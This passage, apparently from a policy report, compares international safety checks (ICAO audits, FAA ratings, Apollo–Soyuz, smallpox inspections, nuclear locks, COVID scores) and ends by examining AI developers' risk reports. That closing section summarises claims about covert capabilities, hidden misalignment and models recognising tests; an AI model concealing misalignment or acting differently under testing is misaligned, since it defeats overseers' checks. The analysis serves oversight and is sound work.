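The terms were also easy to accept. ICAO paid for the audits from its regular budget and applied the same criteria to every state. The first three-year round cost $5 million, or about $27,000 per member. States agreed to use the results only for safety, so that nobody could exploit them for commercial gain. ICAO offered technical help fixing the faults it found.

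Although the audits were called "mandatory", the same resolution urged states to agree to them "always with the consent of the State to be audited", because their sovereignty had to be respected. Each state consents by signing a standard agreement with ICAO, which it may not change. A government can therefore still refuse to be audited, but it can't negotiate an easier audit than other states get. Detra found in 2006 that no state had protested against the programme.

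Kotaite believed that states fell short because they were badly informed or lacked money or laws, not because they lacked the will. This is close to the view of Chayes and Chayes, but Kotaite didn't rely on goodwill alone. While the Assembly was still meeting, Learmount reported in *Flight International* that Kotaite saw the fear of publicity as the sanction that would make the audits effective.

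### An audit from start to finish

After signing the agreement, a state waits for its turn. Each June, ICAO announces which states it will audit the following year. A selected state prepares by describing its aviation industry on an online platform, assessing itself against the audit questions and submitting evidence. ICAO uses this information to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. Many of the auditors are experts on loan from other governments.

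The auditors ask a standard set of "protocol questions" in eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the aviation authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. *Leading a Quest for Transparency* (Rosenkrans, 2007) lists the eight "critical elements" of oversight that the questions test. The right-hand column below puts them in plainer terms.

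| Critical element | What the state needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | A law that gives the authority its powers |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards |
| 3. State system and oversight functions | An authority with clear duties, money and staff |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Inspectors with the right training and experience |
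| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Manuals, checklists and equipment for inspectors |
| 6. Licensing, certification and approval | Checks before a pilot, airline or airport may operate |
| 7. Surveillance | Inspections of those already operating |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action to make sure that faults are fixed |

ICAO groups the first five of its eight critical elements as things a state has to establish and the last three as evidence that the state uses them. A state with excellent laws and no inspections would do well on the first group and badly on the second.

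The auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory. The state's score, its effective implementation (EI), is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Suppose two states each give satisfactory answers to 600 of 800 applicable questions, so both have an EI of 75%. The first state's 200 failures might concern out-of-date manuals and missing forms, while the second's might arise because it never follows up on the faults its inspectors find. The overall score can't distinguish them because it gives every question the same weight. To tell which state is more dangerous, readers have to look at the scores for each element, which ICAO also calculates.

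Each failure leads to a finding, and the state must submit a plan for correcting it, but the plan doesn't close the finding. Rosenkrans describes follow-up visits at which auditors insisted on confirming that the state had done the work and refused to accept "paper commitments", even where ICAO had approved the plan. They also didn't accept a promise to study whether a correction was feasible. Delays were often outside the aviation authority's control, because it was waiting for a ministry or a legislature to approve a law, a budget or new staff.

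ICAO can confirm a state's corrections on site, through a "coordinated validation mission", or by reviewing documents alone. It mostly limits document reviews to questions about what the state has established. A government can therefore raise its score without a visit by passing a law, but it usually has to host inspectors to prove that it enforces the law.

Between visits, ICAO can send a state a "mandatory information request". If the state answers late or incompletely, ICAO can record a finding against it. Under the old arrangement, a state that said nothing was in good standing.

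The most serious audit finding is a significant safety concern (SSC). ICAO raises one when a state lets an airline or another licence holder keep operating below the minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. It then sends the technical details to every member state. An SSC shows that the responsible government isn't providing enough oversight, but it doesn't prove that any particular aircraft is unsafe.

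### How the results became public

States accepted audits much sooner than they accepted disclosure of the results. Under the voluntary programme, only the assessed state saw its results. ICAO gave all its members a summary from 1999 and the full report after 2004. But in November 2004 its Air Navigation Commission rejected a proposal to publicly name the 36 states that had made little progress since their first audits.

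By the end of 2006, 87 of 189 member states had let ICAO post excerpts from their audit reports on a public website. According to AeroSafety World (2008), all had agreed by mid-2008, but each could choose between a full report and a one-page chart. In the same period, ICAO introduced significant safety concerns (SSCs), which it at first shared only with other governments. In 2010 the Assembly told the Council to find a way to make them public. States now accept publication when they sign the audit agreement. ICAO keeps the results of its separate aviation security audits confidential, because a list of weak airports would help attackers.

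Over about a decade, states agreed first to let auditors in, then to let other governments read the reports, and later to let the public see the results. The programme would probably not exist if ICAO had demanded all of this in 1998.

### Continuous monitoring

Until 2010, ICAO audited in fixed cycles. In the 2005 to 2010 cycle, it carried out about 40 audits a year and visited each state at least once. This was expensive for everyone, and a state that had just passed could expect years without another visit. In January 2013, ICAO switched to what it calls continuous monitoring. It now continually collects information from states and other organisations, uses it to decide which states most need attention, and often checks only part of a state's system.

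Full audits have become much rarer as a result. In a working paper for its Assembly, ICAO (2025) counts 97 activities between 2022 and 2024, of which only 36 were full audits. Another 14 were training workshops and 16 were remote document reviews. At 12 full audits a year, ICAO would need more than 15 years to repeat the audit of every state it has audited so far. Targeting makes good use of scarce inspectors if the risk information is right. If it is wrong, a state that appears safe can keep an old score for a long time.

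Auditors are scarce. The programme has 114 qualified auditors and specialists and depends on governments to lend them. States can also put audits off, and ten activities were postponed at their request during the three years. ICAO complains that many requests come too late for it to prepare an audit of another state instead. The problem is worse for its security audits, about 30% of which states ask to postpone. ICAO now wants requests at least 120 days ahead, invites states that miss this deadline to pay the costs, and can escalate to an information request and then a significant safety concern (SSC). States that gave feedback reported 94% satisfaction with the programme's activities, which may mean the audits are helpful or just not very demanding.

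### What the auditors find

By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 member states, and those 187 oversee 99% of international air traffic. Their average effective implementation (EI) score was 67.71%, and 54 of them scored below 60%.

States scored lowest on resolving safety issues (57.14%), the last step, in which the authority has to get a known fault fixed. The next lowest scores were for surveillance (63.07%) and qualified staff (63.21%). Around 40% of the audited states had not fully set up procedures for when an airline fails to correct a fault in time. Half had not acted properly on data showing that an aircraft's reliability was getting worse. More than 45% could not show that their authorities were able to recruit and keep enough qualified people. Of the five parts of competence that an AI developer needs, many of these governments have the knowledge and the written rules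 but lack staff and don't correct known faults.

Between 2014 and 2024 the average score across the eight audit areas rose by 7.7%, according to ICAO's paper. The score for qualified staff rose most, by 14.7%, although this is still one of the weakest elements. The score for accident investigation has hardly changed in recent years. It was 56.12% in May 2019, as Almond noted, and 56.05% at the end of 2024.

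Recent audits are less encouraging. ICAO reports that scores rose in 25 cases, by an average of 11.16 points, and fell in 17, by an average of 16.98. The average change across all 42 cases was a fall of about 0.2 points. These states may not be typical, since ICAO chooses which states to audit partly by risk. But falls averaging 17 points show that oversight can decay. For example, inspectors leave for better-paid jobs, or standards change and national rules don't keep up. Flight Safety Foundation's *Disappearing Act* describes hiring and retaining inspectors as a constant problem in rich and poor countries alike. An audit result is therefore good evidence for a few years at most.

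ICAO raised eleven SSCs in the three years and closed five. At the end of 2024, nine remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One of the nine dated from 2018, so an "immediate" risk had gone uncorrected for about six years. This suggests that a formal warning from ICAO isn't always enough to get a state to fix the problem.

### Where the force comes from

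The Chicago Convention lets ICAO's Council report a state's failures to the other members but gives it no power to impose penalties, such as grounding an airline or fining a government. Blumenkron calls publicity a "quasi-enforcement" power because it allows other states to act on what they learn. Under the Convention, airlines need a country's permission to run scheduled international flights into it, so those states can impose a strong penalty by refusing permission.

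The FAA uses this power through its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, which rates countries rather than airlines. A country in Category 1 meets ICAO's standards. A country in Category 2 lacks the necessary laws, or its aviation authority falls short in an area such as technical expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspections. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing routes to the United States but can't open new ones.

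The FAA can't visit every country, so it also chooses by risk. AeroSafety World (2010) explained that each year the FAA reviewed its records on the countries whose airlines flew to the United States, then 53 of them, and picked ten to visit. It scored each country on earlier inspections of its aircraft, accident reports, and the financial health of the country and its airlines.

The European Union acts against airlines directly, but it can ban every airline from a country whose oversight it doesn't trust. Its first list, in March 2006, banned all the airlines of five states. By June 2026 the list covered 154 airlines, according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026). A banned airline can also lose passengers elsewhere. Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety* reports a survey, published by the Commission, in which only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with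 a listed airline. People don't always do what they tell surveys, though, and only 12% check the list before they fly.

Like the detention of oil tankers that lack the right certificate, these measures give a government a reason to improve its oversight even if it is sure its airlines are safe.

They have less force against a state that has little access to lose. By April 2006, the FAA had published assessments of 99 countries and failed 22 of them, but only ten of the 22 had airlines flying to the United States when they were assessed. Russia had almost no access left to lose when the FAA moved it to Category 2 in April 2022. The downgrade ruled out new routes and partnerships with American airlines (FAA 2022), but the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia was still on ICAO's list of open SSCs at the end of 2024.

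The arrangement is also lopsided. The United States and the European Union can exclude a small country's airlines with little harm to themselves, but few countries could exclude American airlines over the quality of the FAA's work without serious harm to their own interests. Rivals of similar strength would find it harder to penalize each other this way, because each would also harm itself.

### How Costa Rica lost its rating and recovered it

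Costa Rica shows how this pressure works on a country with much to lose. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it had been in Category 1 since 1996. FAA inspectors reassessed its aviation authority in October 2018, and American officials reviewed the results with the authority's staff in February 2019. In May, the FAA announced that Costa Rica did not meet ICAO's standards and moved it to Category 2.

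Costa Rican airlines kept flying to the United States but could not add routes. Air Freight News reports that the FAA carried out further assessments in 2020, met the authority again in January 2021, and then restored the Category 1 rating. Recovery took at least 20 months. The FAA never had to accuse Costa Rica of bad faith or show that one of its aircraft was unsafe, and Costa Rica regained its rating by passing a new assessment rather than by promising to improve.

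The downgrade also came seven months after the inspection, and nobody outside knew in the meantime that the rating was out of date. Airlines can tolerate such delays because accidents are rare even under weak oversight.

Recovery can take far longer. The 48th update of the EU list removed all of Kyrgyzstan's airlines, and the European Commission credited the country's progress in oversight over the previous 20 years. A well-run airline from such a country could be shut out of the European market for most of that time because of its government's failings.

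### Whether the scores track safety

The audits are worthwhile only if better oversight prevents accidents. For the programme's 25th anniversary, ICAO compared the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number there would have been if the ratio of fatal accidents to traffic had stayed at its 1975–1999 low. The projected number rises as traffic grows, but the actual number fell steadily.

The fall is real, but the projection assumes that flying would have become no safer after 1999 without new efforts, even though aircraft, navigation and training were all improving. Using the lowest earlier ratio makes the projection look cautious but doesn't remove that assumption. ICAO's 1997 safety plan included a separate campaign against crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, and the American and European programmes were putting pressure on many of the same states. ICAO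 credits the fall to several initiatives, not to the audits alone. Nearly every state has been audited, so there is no large group of unaudited states for comparison.

Comparing states with one another avoids part of this problem. Spence's *International standardization compliance in aviation* relates each state's compliance with ICAO's standards to its fatality rate, using a statistical method for counts of rare events. But rich countries can afford both more inspectors and newer aircraft, so compliance and safety could be correlated in any such comparison even if inspectors made no difference.

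Accidents are also too rare to test most individual scores. Suppose a country has 200,000 flights a year and a risk of one fatal accident per million flights. It would average one fatal accident every five years, with a 37% chance of having none in any given five years. If bad oversight doubled the risk, that chance would still be 14%. Five years without a fatal accident are therefore weak evidence that a country's oversight is good.

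China has reported the kind of improvement that the programme's supporters hope for. In comments that Rosenkrans quotes, it said its number of safety inspectors more than doubled between 2001 and 2006, to 966, well above the 500 that ICAO's auditors had recommended. It also said its fatal accident rate had dropped from 1.428 per million flight hours in the 1990s to 0.298 over the previous five years. These are the government's own figures, and although the added inspectors may have helped, Chinese airlines also changed in many other ways in those years.

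Canada's ICAO audit score fell from 95 in 2005 to 64 in a later audit, below the world average, according to AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit*. The auditors were concerned about aircraft operations, airports and air navigation. They wanted the government to monitor compliance better and improve air traffic controllers' training and fatigue management. Canada's airlines and transport department replied that the audit had measured regulation and that Canadian flying remained among the safest in the world.

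The reply is fair up to a point, since few people would choose an airline from an average country over a Canadian one because of this score. Experienced airlines with good equipment can stay safe for years under a weak regulator. But a weak regulator offers less protection if one of them starts to cut corners, and an accident record can't reveal that weakness until there is a crash. Rosenkrans gives some support for taking the findings seriously when he writes that people who know what contributed to a crash sometimes find the same factors in ICAO's audit findings on the country from years earlier. This evidence comes from hindsight, and nobody has counted how often auditors wrote similar things about countries that had no crash.

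On this evidence, an EI score measures how well a government could catch a problem but is a poor predictor of how many accidents that government's airlines will have. There is little direct evidence that audits save lives. The case for them rests more on the plausible claim that someone has to find faults and make airlines fix them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In each case, a single faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The FAA had approved the design, and regulators elsewhere had largely relied on its approval. The FAA also rated other countries' oversight, and it had the laws, engineers and procedures that many of them lacked.

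The FAA had also delegated much of the work of checking the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Nine foreign aviation authorities later joined the FAA in a technical review, as Flight Safety Foundation's *Nine CAAs to Join FAA in 737 MAX Review* reported. The reviewers concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Part of the reason was that two Boeing pilots had misled the FAA about the software, as Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department. The competence check failed because the FAA depended on Boeing for information and did not verify enough of it.

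After the first crash, the FAA had both the authority and a reason to ground the aircraft. Its own analysis estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency instead reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded the aircraft the next day and many other countries followed, but the FAA waited until 13 March, three days after the crash.

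An ICAO audit could hardly have caught the fault in MCAS. Its auditors check whether a state has qualified engineers and a procedure for approving designs, and whether it follows that procedure. They don't repeat the safety analysis of a particular aircraft. To find the fault before the crashes, someone independent of Boeing would have had to examine the MCAS software, ask what would happen if its sensor failed, and have the power to delay the aircraft until Boeing had a good answer. The FAA has since moved to bring more independent experts into certification, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Review Planned for U.S. Aerospace System*.

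## Competence checks in spaceflight, virus storage, nuclear weapons and epidemic preparedness

ICAO is a neutral agency, and most of the states it audits are not racing one another, so its record is weak evidence of whether two adversaries would show each other their weaknesses. Washington and Moscow have faced that problem in spaceflight, smallpox storage and nuclear weapons. ICAO's record also doesn't settle how well a good audit score predicts performance in a crisis. The FAA had nearly everything that auditors look for and still let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. Researchers were able to study this second problem using COVID-19.

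### Docking with a rival's spacecraft

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to dock an Apollo spacecraft with a Soyuz in orbit and let the crews visit each other, which they did in July 1975. Each crew would depend on equipment the other country had built, and both countries had recently had crew members die. The pilot of Soyuz 1 died in 1967 when its parachute failed. In 1971 three cosmonauts died on Soyuz 11 after a valve opened on the way home and let out the cabin's air. A fire during a ground test in 1967 killed three Apollo astronauts.

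Neither side tried to certify the other's entire spacecraft. According to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report*, both craft flew with only minor modifications, and the only new module was a docking module that served as an airlock. The crews needed an airlock because Apollo's cabin held nearly pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz normally held ordinary air at full sea-level pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo could have developed decompression sickness.

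Joint working groups concentrated on the points where the two sides' systems had to work together, such as the docking mechanism, its seals, the radios and the link between the two control centres. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), they agreed on a common drawing of the docking system, exchanged seal samples for testing, and tried out full-size docking hardware together in Houston. The work was slow. At a two-week session in Houston, the American chairman of one group complained in his notes that "Translations cannot be trusted", and the book records that a colleague in the communications talks resorted to diagrams and pictures.

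The two sides also exchanged safety assessment reports on how one spacecraft could endanger the other's crew. One danger was that the Soyuz thrusters might fire while the craft were docked. The American analysis found that this would take several failures at once, because the Soyuz propulsion system was passive then, and that Apollo's thrusters could override it anyway. Another danger was that Soyuz might lose pressure with an American on board, so the analysis also covered Soyuz's leak-detection equipment. An engineer today would recognise these arguments as parts of a safety case.

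Soviet engineers explained the Soyuz 11 valve failure and what they had changed since. They were much less open about their rockets and about flights outside the joint project, and American astronauts first saw the Soviet launch site only a few months before the mission. When Soyuz 15 launched in August 1974, the American technical director, Glynn Lunney, asked his counterpart Konstantin Bushuyev about it in one of their regular telephone calls. According to *The Partnership*, Bushuyev replied that it was a test of automatic docking and had nothing to do with the joint mission. He left out that the crew, who never managed to dock, had been trying to board Salyut 3, a military space station.

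The answer was misleading about Soyuz 15, but it was probably good enough for NASA's purpose, because the joint mission wouldn't use the automatic system that had failed. NASA needed reliable information about a particular docking, and could get it from people who kept secrets about almost everything else.

Some members of Congress were not satisfied. Senator William Proxmire, whose subcommittee handled NASA's budget, objected to risking astronauts' lives for the sake of détente. His doubts grew in April 1975, when a Soyuz launch failed and its crew made an emergency landing. Soviet officials told NASA that the rocket was an older model than the one the joint mission would use. Proxmire also questioned whether Soviet controllers could manage two crewed missions at once, because other cosmonauts would be aboard a space station during the joint mission in July.

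NASA relied on its own safety assessments and on those of the independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which was created after the Apollo fire and had been reviewing the joint mission since early 1973. The panel's *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1975) covers Apollo, Soyuz and their joint operation separately. *The Partnership* reports that the panel found that the Apollo spacecraft, its launch vehicle and its ground equipment appeared ready. NASA's historians call Proxmire ill informed, but he was partly right, because the panel could observe American engineers and contractors directly, while most of what it knew about Soyuz must have come from what the Soviet side chose to supply.

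Soyuz performed well, and the most dangerous moment came on the American spacecraft after the two had separated. During Apollo's descent, the crew failed to set the switches that would have shut down its thrusters automatically, and toxic propellant fumes entered the cabin. One astronaut lost consciousness, but all three recovered. A single successful docking is better evidence that rivals can carry out such checks than that the checks were thorough. It is weak evidence of thoroughness because a mission with a 10% chance of disaster would still succeed nine times in ten.

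### Inspecting the last stocks of smallpox

The smallpox checks have lasted far longer. Smallpox has been eradicated, and only the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the Russian centre VECTOR, near Novosibirsk, are allowed to keep the variola virus that causes it. An escape from either could start an epidemic that reached both countries. According to *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), a 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years and publish its reports, after removing sensitive scientific and security details.

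The arrangement treats the two countries alike. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that the same international team inspected both sites in the 2019 round, using a 16-element protocol. Both repositories agreed to the protocol and to the scale for rating faults. Two people from the Russian repository attended the 2017 inspection in Atlanta as observers, though they had to leave while the inspectors conferred and when they delivered their results.

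WHO (2018) describes that visit in detail. It lasted five days, one of which the team spent on the high-containment laboratory, its machinery, the virus store and the isolation hospital. Two inspectors entered the long-term store itself. The team checked the virus inventory, risk assessments, training records, reports of near misses, emergency drills, air filters, waste treatment and security. It graded each fault:

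- *Priority 1:* an improvement is advisable.
- *Priority 2:* the repository must act in good time.
- *Priority 3:* the repository must act immediately.

The inspectors found nothing in the third category, but they did report some specific problems. Trainees had signed their training records, but trainers hadn't always done so. Some back-up filters were still missing from the regular maintenance programme. The team had asked the isolation hospital for a document showing that its fumigation procedure worked, and the hospital had not supplied it. CDC had 30 days to propose a plan to address these problems.

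The inspectors also followed up on faults from earlier visits. Air hoses had repeatedly trapped the gloves of laboratory workers' protective suits, and CDC was now replacing the couplings. A 2013 complaint about the lack of a systematic approach to assessing risk was not resolved until 2017. A repository that stores a frozen virus can take four years to fix such a problem without much danger, provided its other controls hold.

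WHO times its inspections for the annual shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory, so that the team can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. This timing leaves a large gap in what inspectors can observe. In 2017 they saw nobody doing practical work, so they partly compensated by choosing a recorded transfer of material, watching the security footage and comparing it with the written procedure. The footage was a response to an earlier recommendation, which had therefore improved the inspection method as well as the laboratory.

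The inspections have continued despite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the US withdrawal from WHO. WHO lists visits to CDC in May 2022, May 2024 and April–May 2026, and to VECTOR in October 2023 and November 2025. The United States finished leaving WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), and let WHO's team into Atlanta about three months later. By leaving, it lost its vote in the assembly that sets the inspectors' mandate.

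However, the two-year schedule has slipped. WHO lists no visit to VECTOR for the four years and eight months between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic was probably the main cause, since CDC also went three years without a visit. During that gap, in September 2019, a gas explosion at VECTOR injured a worker, although Russian officials said it involved no dangerous organisms. Publication can also be slow. The report on CDC's May 2022 inspection, listed by WHO (2024), has a 2024 reference number, so outsiders may have waited about two years for it.

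Every published verdict has been favourable, including the latest one on CDC, where WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction. Both laboratories may well deserve this. But WHO has no other laboratories to inspect and can enter these two only with their hosts' consent, so its teams have a reason to avoid offending them. A reader can't easily tell whether a favourable report reflects a good laboratory or the inspectors' tact.

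The inspections also cover only declared stocks. In June 2014, workers at another American facility found 16 forgotten vials, some of them labelled as variola. Six contained live virus, including one strain unknown to science. No inspection of the Atlanta repository could have found them. The inspections don't cover Russia's other laboratories either. WHO and the United States had to press Moscow for information after a worker died at an anti-plague institute in Siberia in the autumn of 2026, according to *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026).

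The agreement on smallpox may also be easy to keep because neither country gains much by being careless. A laboratory that skipped a filter check would save a little money but wouldn't get ahead of a rival. WHO has to approve any research with the live virus, and WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says the World Health Assembly in 2024 endorsed keeping the stocks, with a review due by 2029.

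### Helping a rival keep its weapons safe

Nuclear weapons offer a much larger advantage, and neither side would let the other inspect its warheads for safety. Each still had reason to fear that the other's weapons might go off by accident or an officer might fire one without permission. The United States sometimes responded by offering help, most famously the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code.

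Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines why the United States shared this kind of technology in some cases and refused in others.

| Country and period | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Made the idea of the locks public |
| Russia, 1990s | Worked with Russian weapons laboratories on the security of warheads and nuclear material |
| China, 1990s | Declined to share the locks |
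| Pakistan, 2000s | Paid for equipment and training to guard its weapons, but withheld the locks |

The United States described its locks in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, yet withheld them from Pakistan when the two countries were partners against al-Qaeda, so friendship doesn't explain this pattern. Ding attributes it to the technology itself. A government can explain the basic idea of a coded lock in a speech without revealing how its weapons work. More advanced systems are built deep into a warhead, and engineers can't put everything they know about them in a document. They have to work side by side with the recipient's engineers, and can easily end up discussing weapon design.

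Such work requires scientists who already trust each other to respect those limits. American and Soviet weapons scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and several of the same laboratories cooperated after the Soviet Union collapsed. American contacts with China's weapons laboratories began only in the 1990s and broke down at the end of the decade amid American accusations of espionage. The United States and China had cooperated for longer in civilian science, which Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, dates to the political opening of the early 1970s. He writes that China came late to nuclear power and nuclear safety and was eager to learn. But experience with civilian reactors didn't give either side a safe way to talk about warheads.

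Four cases can't rule out other explanations. American officials worried that treaty obligations and domestic law barred them from sharing the locks with Pakistan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That concern wouldn't explain why they also refused China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state. They also worried that a country with better locks might feel safe enough to keep its weapons assembled and ready to fire. In Tan's model, safer AI systems can similarly make developers more willing to race. The Soviet and Russian cases involved many of the same people and institutions, so they don't count as two independent successes.

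Unlike inspectors, those who give help may never learn whether it worked. Soviet planners could find out from the 1962 speech that such locks existed and why they were useful, but the speech gave Washington no way to check whether they installed any. Recipients may also distrust the help. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons, so they might have refused the locks even if the United States had offered them.

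RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It stresses that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but also that advice on making Chinese AI safer might make it more capable. It therefore suggests that the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical methods. This would protect American secrets but give little help to a Chinese developer that wanted to make its systems safer and didn't know how.

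The contacts that Ding considers necessary have weakened in the nuclear field. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from the two countries still met there unofficially in July 2026. If Ding is right, such meetings are worth continuing even when they produce no agreement, because a government that wants help in an emergency won't have time to build relationships that take years to form.

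### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Epidemic preparedness is a better test of whether scores predict performance, because almost every country faced the same virus within a few months. Two sets of scores existed before the pandemic. WHO introduced one of them, the Joint External Evaluations, in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Participation is voluntary. A country first assesses itself, then foreign experts visit for about a week and agree with its officials on scores from 1 to 5 for capacities such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. More than 100 countries had taken part before the pandemic.

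The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from public information, without requiring visits or consent. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, Britain came second and New Zealand came 35th. Over the next two years, the United States and Britain had some of the worst Covid-19 death rates among rich countries, and New Zealand had one of the best.

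*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness are not correlated with countries' COVID-19 detection response time and mortality outcome* (Najmul Haider and colleagues, 2020) compares both sets of scores with how quickly each country found its first case and how many deaths per million it had reported by 1 July 2020. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but neither predicted these outcomes well. The time to the first case depended mainly on how likely travellers from China were to bring in the virus. Countries with higher scores tended to report somewhat more deaths per million, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluations.

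Age is part of the reason, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries have both older populations and better scores. In Haider and colleagues' model, each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over went with about 10% more deaths. For two countries with the same scores, the model predicts about 2.6 times as many deaths in the one with ten points more. Once the model took age into account, neither score had a clear effect on deaths.

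The comparison is also distorted when countries record different shares of their deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-prepared country has 1,000 deaths per million and records 90% of them, while a badly prepared one has 1,500 and records 40%. The official figures are then 900 and 600, so the well-prepared country appears to have done worse.

Later studies tried to correct for both problems and reached different answers. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) estimated true infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for factors such as age and income. It found no meaningful link between either score and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust was a much better predictor. If the association is causal, raising people's trust in one another everywhere to at least the level in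 Denmark would have prevented about 40% of infections. That assumption is very uncertain, since trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) obtained a more favourable result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what would be expected in normal years, including deaths that doctors never attributed to the virus. After adjusting for age and income, they found that countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality. But the finding depended on one set of estimates and disappeared when they used those of WHO or *The Economist*. Where death records are poor, all such estimates come from statistical models, whose assumptions can create or hide an association of this size. Some of the researchers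 had also worked on the index.

Together, the studies suggest that the scores partly reflect a country's capacities but do little to predict how it will use them. The United States had excellent laboratories, but its first official test for the virus was faulty, and national and state leaders disagreed for months about basic precautions. Officials had already seen signs of such trouble in 2019, when the US government ran a long exercise called *Crimson Contagion*, which simulated an influenza pandemic starting in China. A draft report that October described agencies that were confused about who was in charge. The index still ranked the United States first that month, and few of the faults were fixed in the few months before the pandemic.

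Preparation still matters, because a country with no laboratory can't test anyone, however wise its leaders are. COVID-19 was also a single event, and island nations that could close their borders had an advantage they might not have in the next epidemic. The safer conclusion is that a low score is stronger evidence than a high one.

### What made checks between rivals possible

In the two cases where rivals let outsiders check them, the checks were narrow in scope. Apollo–Soyuz engineers could list the ways one spacecraft might harm the other's crew, and a small team can inspect a virus repository in five days. A national health system is too large to check this way, so its evaluators have to ask whether capacities exist, and their questions don't cover much of what decides the outcome of an epidemic.

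A shared interface gave the engineers a legitimate reason to ask about each other's hardware. A Soviet engineer could ask about an American seal because his own hardware had to press against it. The smallpox laboratories aren't physically connected, so a physical connection can't be essential. Their common protocol and rating scale partly served the same purpose by settling in advance what an inspector could ask.

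Whether rivals cooperated seems to have depended more on how much secret information the technology contained than on how well they were getting along. Détente helped Apollo–Soyuz, but smallpox inspections continued despite the war in Ukraine, and the United States refused to share its nuclear weapon locks with China while the two countries were trading and talking freely. A modern weapon lock may reveal how the warhead around it works, whereas a docking ring or an air filter contains little that helps an adversary. When rivals could separate the safety question from the secret, they could get an answer without trusting each other about everything. NASA did this when it asked only whether Soyuz 15 affected the joint flight.

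They also had time. The Apollo–Soyuz engineers had three years to find and fix faults, and could have postponed the launch with some embarrassment. CDC could take four years to close a finding because the virus stayed in its freezer meanwhile. Neither side would have lost to the other by stopping to make a repair.

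## How an AI developer's competence can be checked

An AI developer that stops to fix a fault may fall behind its rivals. Its systems also change within months, so an assessor can't let a fault wait four years, as WHO's inspectors did in Atlanta. The assessor has to judge quickly whether the developer can find and control misalignment in systems already in use inside the company. The available evidence includes the developer's written account of the risk, its tests, its monitoring, its decisions to stop or go ahead, and its response to past incidents.

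### What a risk report should contain

In a risk report, a developer explains how its systems could cause a catastrophe and how likely it thinks that is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on misalignment that takes the form of a safety case, with a main conclusion, claims that support it and evidence for each claim. In simplified form, Anthropic claims that:

- its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing
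- the misalignment it already knows about would probably do little harm
- severe hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely
- hidden misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances would probably do little harm
- safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, although Anthropic is less sure of this if the misalignment is both hidden and pervasive

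An assessor can ask what evidence would disprove each of these claims, which is much harder to do with a bare assurance that a model is safe. Anthropic also lists reasons it may be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

A risk report fails when its conclusion is stronger than its evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the argument and judged that it did not adequately support this conclusion.

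Developers can also be wrong about their own controls. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its two reports. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months. The disclosure was candid, but good checks would have found the gap much sooner.

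### When a safety case becomes paperwork

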